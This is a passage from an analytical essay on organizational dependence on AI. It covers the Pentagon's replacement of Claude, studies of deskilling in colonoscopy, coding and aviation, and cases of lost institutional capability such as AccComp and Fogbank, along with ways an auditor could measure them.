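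Finally, some people delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

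The courts gave managers reason to wait, since one who had rebuilt everything by July could easily have had to do the work twice. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two legal designations against Anthropic. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 on September 25, four days before the deadline, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

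These delays make the seven months a poor measure of how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. That period includes the time it took to approve and connect other models, but also the time people spent waiting for orders or hoping for a reversal. In an emergency that everyone took seriously, the Pentagon might have moved faster, perhaps with less checking.

### Predictions and the actual time

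Most outside predictions were too pessimistic, if the official account of the outcome is broadly right. Before the ban, Defense One's sources thought the military might need three months or longer to regain a comparable tool on classified networks, and perhaps twelve months or longer to replace the capability. Saunders estimated that certification alone would take at least a year. The Pentagon signed up replacements for its classified networks in about two months and said it had finished the whole removal in a little over seven months.

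The Pentagon's first schedule for removing Claude was too optimistic by about a month. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The Pentagon had help that an organization in a sudden crisis might not get. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that by early March the department was asking 25 "power users" to try rival models. Suppliers wanted the business, and senior officials wanted the switch to succeed. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked", but the public accounts don't explain which approval steps officials shortened or whether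 they skipped any.

### Was Claude load-bearing?

The military probably depended on Claude for some of its work in February, but the evidence is indirect. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude said it was mainly used to sift through intelligence reports, summarize them and find patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days.

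Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours (interview reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan, 2026). Fifty people working for 14 days is 700 days of work, so planning 1,000 strikes every day by hand would take 700 people working without a day off. Sankar's company sells the software, and he did not separate Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's. But if his figures are roughly right, losing AI overnight would have slowed the planning sharply unless hundreds of trained planners were available.

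Whether that would count as failure depends on the minimum pace the military needed. It fought earlier wars more slowly, and the Pentagon has not published a minimum number of strikes to plan or reports to read per day. The Pentagon may have kept using Claude during the war because it could not work without it, or because it could have managed but saw no reason to work more slowly for six months.

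The phase-out tested the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier, not its ability to work without AI, because other models took over as Claude left. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can run on their own machines. The case shows that the department could end its dependence on one supplier in months, but gives no reason to think it could have done so in a day.

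The removal barely tested dependence on AI in general. An official told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large data sets with tools like Microsoft Excel. People therefore still had a way to do some of the work. The official did not say how many searches they did, how long these took or how often they produced a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether this fallback could have kept a whole service running.

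The Pentagon may have grown more reliant on AI while it was removing Claude. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once. Michael's remedy for the dependence was to add suppliers. "Never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model," he said in May. But adding suppliers does not reduce the military's reliance on language models, and having several models inside Maven does not protect the military against losing Palantir.

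A new model could also make the Pentagon dependent on one supplier again. By May the Pentagon was already interested in Anthropic's Mythos Preview because of its ability to find security flaws in software, and the government had drafted policies that would let agencies use it. If the Pentagon's four other suppliers can't do this work well, having them would do little to reduce its dependence on Anthropic for it.

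### What secrecy hides

Sankar said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. Palantir has an interest in that answer, since Sankar also said that the ability to switch models was driving its commercial growth. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But an IT contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are mostly reports of what people prefer. Models also improved during those months, so a newer ChatGPT might well beat the Claude that staff had used in February even if changing suppliers had caused serious disruption.

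Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email. Because of those limits, this comparison does not measure the effect of removing Claude either.

To judge the effect on operations, an outsider would need to know how long analysts took to process reports before, during and after the switch, how many errors they missed, and which missions kept Claude under an exemption. The Pentagon declined to discuss details of the transition with Scientific American, and most of the relevant records would be classified.

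## Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

Staff who struggle without an AI system may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may not be trying hard. Suppose the claims office takes its tool away and three assessors each clear 6 cases a day by hand. Asha cleared 8 a day before the tool arrived and has slowed since, which is *deskilling*. Ben joined later and has always worked from the tool's drafts, so he had no unaided skill to lose. Carol could still clear 8, but she puts difficult files aside because she is used to getting an answer in seconds.

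All three add equally to the backlog, but Asha needs practice, Ben needs teaching and Carol needs a reason to persist. To show that Asha has lost skill, the manager needs a record of her unaided work from before the tool. Comparing her with colleagues who never stopped working by hand also helps, because the files may have become harder for everyone. The manager can fairly compare Ben with someone who spent as many months learning the job without AI. For Carol, the manager can count the files she abandons, time her work on the rest, and see whether a bonus changes her output. Most studies of AI and skill lack at least one of these kinds of evidence, so it is often unclear which effect they found.

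### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before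 the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their detection rate was almost the same in the last phase as in the first.

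| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided examinations compared | 795 before AI arrived, 648 after | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI use during the later unaided work | Yes, on other days | None |
| Unaided detection rate | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 29.7%, then 30.0% |

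The Polish fall may have a cause other than AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations even with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with a change in patients or workload, which would lower detection both with and without AI.

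Chance may also explain part of the fall. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if good luck had raised their initial rates. Five of the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the other 14 fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in three months for unrelated reasons. By the same argument, they were unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like. Their explanation is that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is a loss of effort rather than skill. Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would have helped test this, but the study had none.

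The Norwegian study is also consistent with a real loss of skill. It counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, which doctors measured by eye. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the growths that doctors missed there were less advanced ones. If most of those were smaller than 5 mm, the same loss could have occurred in Norway without affecting the study's results.

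The Norwegian sample was also too small to exclude a moderate loss. Among experienced doctors, the detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but given the statistical uncertainty, the later rate could plausibly be between about 23% and 31%. Among less experienced doctors, it went from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a significant change after adjustment. This group did 476 of the 688 examinations planned for the last phase, and three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

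Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to a day when the AI suddenly fails, and the Norwegian result is the better guide to the months after a permanent removal. An average over the whole last phase could easily hide a bad first week.

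The Polish study is a good reason to test for deskilling but does not establish it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also concludes that the existing evidence doesn't show how large or lasting such harm is. The Norwegian study makes a large and lasting loss less likely, at least for polyps of 5 mm or more. Neither study followed doctors who never used AI over the same months for comparison. The Norwegian study also found no sign that AI helped its experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

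### Learning a skill with AI

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill to do it alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a randomized trial at Anthropic in which Shen and Tamkin asked professional software engineers to learn a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) they had not used before. Those who had AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it.

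This was a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, since nobody knew the library beforehand. How people used the AI seemed to matter. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who stayed engaged with the material learned more than those who delegated the work to the AI. But the engineers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have both stayed engaged and learned more anyway.

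Trainee doctors in Poland had the opposite experience. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 examinations alone. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. They also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look closely, but more than a third of the timings are missing. With only three doctors in each group, one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

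The two tools help in different ways. The colonoscopy tool marks a spot, and the doctor still has to steer the camera, judge the growth and remove it. A coding assistant can do the whole exercise. A trainee would probably have more chance to learn with a claims tool that highlights the relevant page of a medical file than with one that drafts the decision.

AI can also help people learn from text. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a later test taken without it. A single study session raised scores by about one standard deviation, and using AI raised them by roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage remained a week later. AI users were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the initial gain may not have been learning.

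Long-term evidence is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. This pattern didn't appear among users who had also reached major competitions that ban AI, probably because these competitions select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising. The study can't prove that AI slowed anyone down, but it suggests that two people with equally good AI-assisted work can have very different skills.

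### Experiments that took AI away

Other experiments gave people AI for one session, then removed it and tested them immediately. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 participants recruited online. The AI groups worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, then lost access without warning and faced three more problems alone. In the reading experiment, the AI group solved 76% of those last three problems and skipped 8%. Participants who never had AI during the experiment solved 89% and skipped 1%.

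The first of two experiments with fractions found a larger gap, 57% against 74%. But it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that check by asking the AI. The second experiment tested everyone's arithmetic before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so deskilling can't explain these results. Lower effort explains some of them. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, and they could skip a problem with one click. Skipping doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because in the reading experiment the AI group also did worse on the questions they attempted, getting about 83% right compared with 90% for the others. They may have tried less hard on those as well. In the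 fractions experiments, the AI group had also missed some practice, because the other group had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems by hand and seen the solution after each mistake.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) did not find that using AI made people worse at working without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a problem at a fictional business and write to their boss with a solution. Some had an AI assistant for this task, but everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. More educated participants did about equally well either way.

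A third result falls in between, as an AI coach neither taught players much nor harmed them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with an AI coach that knew the best move, while 100 others played it alone. Players with the coach finished with about 27 of the 64 discs, and the others with about 22. Both groups then played two similar positions without AI, and the coached group's lead shrank to a quarter of a disc.

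The experiments tested different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the Argentine experiment, participants could answer the later questions by remembering what they and the AI had just worked out. Liu and colleagues set new problems, which people had to solve from scratch. The Othello positions were also new, but the players without a coach had practised on only one earlier position, so those with a coach had missed little practice.

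The studies also gave participants different incentives. In Argentina, the best performers earned gift cards worth about 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, and the questions without AI counted towards the prize. Liu and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers. An employee with a patient waiting is probably motivated more like the participants in Argentina, but one with a long queue of routine files may be more like those in Liu and colleagues' study.

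The way people used AI mattered in all three. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. In Othello, players who often asked the coach for the next move did better with it and worse without it, while those who often explained their own thinking did better once it was removed.

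The Argentine experiment shows that AI can hide this difference. Cruces and colleagues compared heavy users of the assistant who spent a long time on the task with heavy users who finished quickly. The two groups wrote about equally good letters to the boss, but the slower workers scored two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the questions they answered without AI.

These comparisons don't prove that asking for hints preserves skill, because people who like to think for themselves may both ask for hints and do well alone. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, provides better evidence because the students did not choose which version of the AI they used. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they lost it, but a version that acted more like a tutor avoided part of the harm.

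The three experiments that removed AI each lasted no longer than a single session. That is long enough to show that people put in less effort or miss some practice, but finding out whether a practised adult loses a skill would take months or years.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots offer a much longer record, because they have worked with automation for decades. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had largely kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and noticing when something was wrong.

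Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether pilots lose manual flying skills when they fly all the time but leave much of the work to computers. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off various automatic systems. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to move the controls turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival without either, they left the planned course in only one of 48 chances. They missed their assigned speed in seven of 48, compared with four of 48 under full automation.

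The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 still remembered how to tune the old radio equipment and fly to a beacon. But seven misjudged the point where a pilot must break off a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended too low. Only one completed the whole exercise without an error.

The pilots also had trouble with faulty instruments after researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 said that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet away from their assigned altitude. Five never checked the other altimeters, which were working. Pilots who said they practised such problems in airline training did no better, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

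Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots navigated before they had flight computers. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in the old method, and none still practised it. Forgetting is therefore the most plausible explanation, and it agrees with the 1971 results. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight also made more navigation errors. They may have stopped keeping track of the route while the computer flew it, as some AI users stop following the argument.

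The comparison with pilots is discouraging for office work, because deciding an insurance claim depends almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded, such as remembering the steps, keeping track of what is missing and noticing that two documents disagree. An assessor has few hand-eye skills to fall back on. Office workers may also start from a lower level of skill, because airlines train and test pilots to a high standard before letting them rely on automation, while a new assessor may use AI from the first day.

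Office work is more forgiving than flying in other respects. An assessor who forgets a rule can look it up or ask a colleague, while a pilot may have only seconds to act. Many assessors also get some practice while using AI. An assessor who reads the whole file and corrects the AI's draft still exercises judgement, unlike one who approves each draft after a glance. The studies of pilots are therefore a good guide to which office skills to test first, but not to how fast those skills fade.

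### What to measure in each person

When staff decide randomly chosen cases without AI, the office should record each person's speed, errors and abandoned cases, as well as the total. Their results with AI are no substitute, because they can overstate how well people work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found this in a study with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

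People's opinions of their own skill are also unreliable. After playing Othello positions without AI, players who'd had a coach earlier rated their success higher than the other group did, although they had played no better. An assessor who says "I could still do this by hand" may be making the same mistake.

The test should include unusual files, such as ones with a missing document, a contradiction or a rare treatment. Testing only routine files would be like asking the pilots only to hold a steady course, which they could still do. The office should change the unusual files every time so that staff don't just learn the test. It should also report results separately for people who once did the job unaided and those who arrived after the tool, since only the first group can have lost the skill.

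Chance can change one person's score a lot. In Norway, one experienced doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second doctor did only 47 examinations in the last phase. At the claims office, reliably showing that one person's error rate had doubled from 4% to 8% would take about 550 unaided cases in each test, or 92 days of work at 6 cases a day. Eleven cases from each of the 50 staff would give the same total and show roughly whether the office as a whole had got worse. Difficult files make it easier to detect a decline in one person. If an assessor used to catch half of all planted faults and now catches a quarter, about 55 faulty files per test would usually reveal the change. A drop on fewer files justifies testing that person again but doesn't establish that they have lost the skill.

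The most valuable test is the one given before an office starts using AI, because that baseline can't be measured later. An office that already uses AI should test its staff now and treat the result as its baseline. New staff need their first test when their training ends.

No study has established how often to repeat such a test for office work. A second test after three months would be early enough to catch a change as fast as the one reported in Poland. After that, testing every four to six months is a reasonable start. The 1971 study found clear forgetting after four months without flying, and American rules bar pilots from flying by instruments if they have not practiced in the past six months. Staff who still read every file may need testing less often, and the office can lengthen the interval if their scores hold steady. The office should test sooner when the tool takes over a new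 part of the job, such as sending decisions that staff used to check, because staff may stop practicing that part the same day.

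## How can an organization lose the ability to work without AI?

An office could lose the ability to work without AI even if tests show that each employee works as well without it as ever. It may have too few employees, or the only one who understood the awkward cases may have left. The forms and software that the staff learned to use may also no longer exist.

### An accounting firm that dropped its software

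One of the best-documented cases involves older, rule-based software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, given the name AccComp. In 2008 the firm began using a program that calculated how much value its clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost each year and filled in the tax forms. Finnish accounting and tax rules can give different figures for this loss, so the difference has to be tracked, which the program did automatically. In 2015 managers wanted a single system for all accounting and switched to one that lacked this function.

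An earlier account of the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), found that the accountants could not list everything the old program did. One recalled that the firm had left out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that tracked the gap.

Nothing seemed wrong for months. Then clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match, and AccComp had to hire the old program's makers to trace the errors. It sent its accountants on compulsory courses and had them write manuals. The accountants also worked out some of the old program's methods from past client files that they could still open in the program. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

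The evidence comes from interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They recalled events from years earlier, and nobody had measured their work before or after. The study is therefore better evidence of how such a loss happens than of how large it is.

### Fewer people and fewer beginners

The simplest way for an organization to lose the ability to work without AI is to stop replacing people who leave. As in the claims office, the remaining staff can be fully skilled but far too few. An auditor can compare the number of people who could do the work unaided today with the number needed to handle today's volume manually. Former staff who have moved to other departments count only if their new managers would release them.

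A firm can also keep all its experts and stop hiring beginners. AI often takes over the routine work that beginners used to learn from, so the firm has less reason to employ them. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI makes senior engineers faster but can harm younger colleagues, who benefit from working alongside experts.

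Some firms already say they need fewer recruits. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* cites Salesforce, a business software company, which said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. This does not yet show a loss of expertise. An auditor can check whether expertise is at risk by comparing the number of trainees who will qualify in the next five years with the number of experts likely to leave.

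### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Staff know many things that appear in no manual, such as which hospital usually sends incomplete files and whom to phone about it. Texas McCombs' *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart* describes an article by Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Liisa Välikangas on this shared knowledge, including work routines and tricks of the trade that colleagues pass on by word of mouth. An organization can lose this knowledge when the person who has it leaves. Colleagues may also stop passing it on if they ask an AI system instead of each other.

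AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules on fixed assets and teaching them to the others. This seemed efficient while the program worked. But the accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon after, when the firm most needed someone who understood the rules.

An auditor can list who could do each step of the work without help, and treat any step that only one person could do as a warning. The auditor can also give an employee an unusual case and the written manual, and note each time the employee has to ask a colleague.

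### Procedures, records and software built around the AI system

After adopting an AI system, an organization usually rewrites its instructions to fit it. Under a new procedure, staff might open the system's draft, check the risk score and send anything above 7 to a supervisor. Without the system there is no draft or score, so even a skilled employee has no procedure to follow.

*AI Debris*, a June 2026 paper by Victor Frimpong, calls such leftovers procedural debris. It distinguishes them from capability debris, the loss of human skill and judgement. An auditor looks for procedural debris by comparing the instructions from before the AI system with those in use after its removal, and for capability debris by testing how well staff do the original task unaided.

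An AI system can also change an organization's records. Suppose a model labels some customers "high risk" and the firm later withdraws the model. If the labels stay in the files, staff may treat them as facts, and the firm may train its next model on them. An auditor can check whether each label shows who or what produced it.

Frimpong's argument is mostly theoretical, and the two cases in the paper give it limited support. In one, Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's". Nobody has published how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, and Frimpong accepts that any lasting influence on them is inferred.

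The other case, which is much better documented, is the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021. This is evidence of lasting harm to families and lost public trust, but it does not show that officials had become unable to assess claims without the algorithm.

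An organization may also scrap the software that people used before AI. An auditor can ask the technical team to start the old program and run last month's cases through it. If the licence has expired or nobody knows the password, the organization should not count the program as a fallback.

### Work that grows beyond what people can do

An organization can become unable to work without AI even if it keeps all its people, skills and software. Suppose a company's ten lawyers used to check the 200 largest of its 2,000 contracts each month. With an AI tool, they now check all 2,000. Without the tool, they could still check 200 by hand, but the other 1,800 would go unchecked.

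This may not matter if the company can go back to checking the largest contracts. But if it has since promised its insurer to check every contract, it can't keep that promise without the tool. The Pentagon may face the same problem if its plans now depend on staff preparing strikes as fast as they do with AI.

An auditor can compare the organization's current volume of work with the largest volume people ever handled by hand. The auditor should also list every promise the organization has made since it adopted the AI system, because these promises determine whether it can go back to doing less.

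### When the AI system needs the lost expertise

The loss of human expertise may eventually make the AI system worse. In *Fading Memories* (*Academy of Management Review*), Gerlach and Lange (2026) regard traditional rule-based software as a stable store of an organization's knowledge. They contrast it with machine-learning models, which depend on past data and so become outdated when conditions change.

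*The AI knowledge trap* (University of Passau, 2026) describes a cycle in which using an AI model erodes the expertise needed to repair it, and mentions factory quality control as an example. Once a model inspects the parts, experienced inspectors get less practice or leave, and new ones learn less. If the factory later changes its materials, the model may start to miss defects. To repair it, the factory needs experts who can supply new training data, check whether the model still measures the right things and recognize its mistakes. If those experts have left, the repair may be poor. Inspectors who trust the model may then learn its errors, which makes the next repair harder.

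Gerlach and Lange built this theory from existing research and collected no new data, so they do not show how often the cycle occurs or how fast it runs. The theory fits best where a firm trains its own model. A firm that rents a general-purpose model leaves the training to its supplier, but it still needs people who can tell whether the answers are right for its cases. An auditor can ask who judged the model's answers when it was last updated, and whether those people had learned the work before the model was introduced.

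A firm can lose its expertise even when its software never becomes outdated, as happened at AccComp. The supplier updated AccComp's program whenever the law changed, and the program worked reliably for seven years. The supplier kept the knowledge that AccComp lost. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that this gives a supplier more bargaining power over its customer.

### Fogbank

A US government agency lost the ability to make a secret material for nuclear warheads, for reasons unrelated to AI, and public auditors examined the cost of regaining it. The material, codenamed Fogbank, is used in some warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on its submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. The government later ended production and dismantled the facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

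In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more of a material called Fogbank. Making more was difficult because the agency had kept few records of how it made the material, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a March 2009 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

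The NNSA recognized the risk and made a sensible plan to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would experiment in the pilot plant and consider developing a substitute.

The agency did not follow the plan properly. It moved money away from the pilot plant after 2003 and did only part of the intended work there. It also dropped the idea of a substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency had warned against this assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead programme. The new plant opened about a year late. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so it had little recent experience of managing such projects.

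In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The agency overspent by $69 million:

| Reason for the overspending | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
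| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, including its technicians' skills | $24 million |

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports an explanation from a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Engineers had reconstructed the process from old records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original, and the warheads needed the missing impurity to work as intended. The engineers had to change the process to put the impurity back, and the NNSA recertified it in 2008. The records had evidently not shown that the impurity mattered.

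The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had warned of this kind of loss in their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They drew on interviews with weapons designers to argue that the work relies heavily on judgement that people learn from one another and can't fully write down. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would partly have to reinvent them. Fogbank suggests that something similar is true of manufacturing.

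The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the difficulty of building a new production line from scratch, which the retirements had made harder. It also said it had solved all the problems. The Center argued that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of expertise.

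Both explanations are probably partly right. The agency needed time to relearn the process because it had lost knowledge, and it then wasted much of that time through poor management. GAO notes that the new plant was delayed almost exactly as long as the warhead. The $69 million therefore reflects poor management as well as lost knowledge. It also understates the full cost of recovery, because it leaves out what the agency had already planned to spend.

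The Fogbank case differs from AI in several ways. Fogbank is secret, so the NNSA could not hire experts from a competitor or send its staff on a public course, as AccComp did. The NNSA had also stopped making the material, whereas a firm whose AI system is still running has a steady supply of real cases on which people could practise. If the firm loses one AI system, another may be able to help teach them. However, the NNSA knew from the start that it had a problem, while a firm may not notice one until its AI system stops.

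### Companies that changed their minds

When the Swedish payments company Klarna publicly reversed its plan to replace people with AI, it still had most of the capability it needed. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It had never stopped using human agents, many of whom worked for outside contractors.

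In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and gave the staff the option of keeping them.

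The bank's mistake resembles what *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* calls capability masking, in which managers see an AI system's output and wrongly conclude that the system has replaced the human capability behind the work. The idea is useful, but the paper synthesizes other research and does not measure how often this happens.

Neither company's reversal shows how long it takes to rebuild a lost capability. Reversals like these are also a biased sample, because a company can reverse course quickly only if it still has the people it needs or can easily hire them. A company that has lost the ability to work without AI may have to keep the AI system, and so never make the news.

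### Why recovery is slower than loss

A firm can stop hiring in a day, but it may need years to train an expert. Suppose a department has 40 experts and two retire each year. It normally hires two beginners a year, who each take five years to qualify. After introducing an AI system, it stops hiring for eight years, then hires four beginners a year.

| End of year | What has happened | Experts | Trainees |
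|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal hiring until now | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | No new trainees for five years | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | The manager notices the shortage and decides to hire four people a year | 34 | 0 |
| 13 | The first new trainees are about to qualify | 24 | 20 |
| 21 | The department has as many experts as at the start | 40 | 20 |

The department looks best at the end of year 5. It has as many experts as ever and no trainees to pay, and the AI system may have increased its output. But even if it started hiring the next day, it would lose ten experts before the first new one qualified.

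By the time the manager acts, the department has lost six experts and will lose ten more before anyone can replace them. Training also becomes harder, because the number of experts per trainee falls from four to 1.2 by year 13. Hiring experts from elsewhere would help, unless other firms stopped training beginners at the same time.

The numbers are invented, but something similar can happen to skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that good results made accountants and managers complacent. The accountants stopped checking the program's reports, and the managers encouraged further training but did not require it. The team leader recalled that everything seemed fine as long as they had the program.

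An organization can notice deskilling early if someone looks for the signs. Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark, was too pessimistic when he told Communications of the ACM that it will be "visible only in hindsight". After AccComp switched systems, the head of the unit asked an accountant where some of the numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the old program's report. An auditor could have asked the same question years before the switch.

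### Capabilities that are not worth keeping

Organizations have good reason to give up some capabilities. Practising an old skill takes time that staff could spend learning a new one, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people must give up obsolete skills to benefit from technology. Few drivers of automatic cars need to practise changing gear by hand. AccComp later tried to automate more of the repetitive work in its new system, while still expecting its accountants to understand it.

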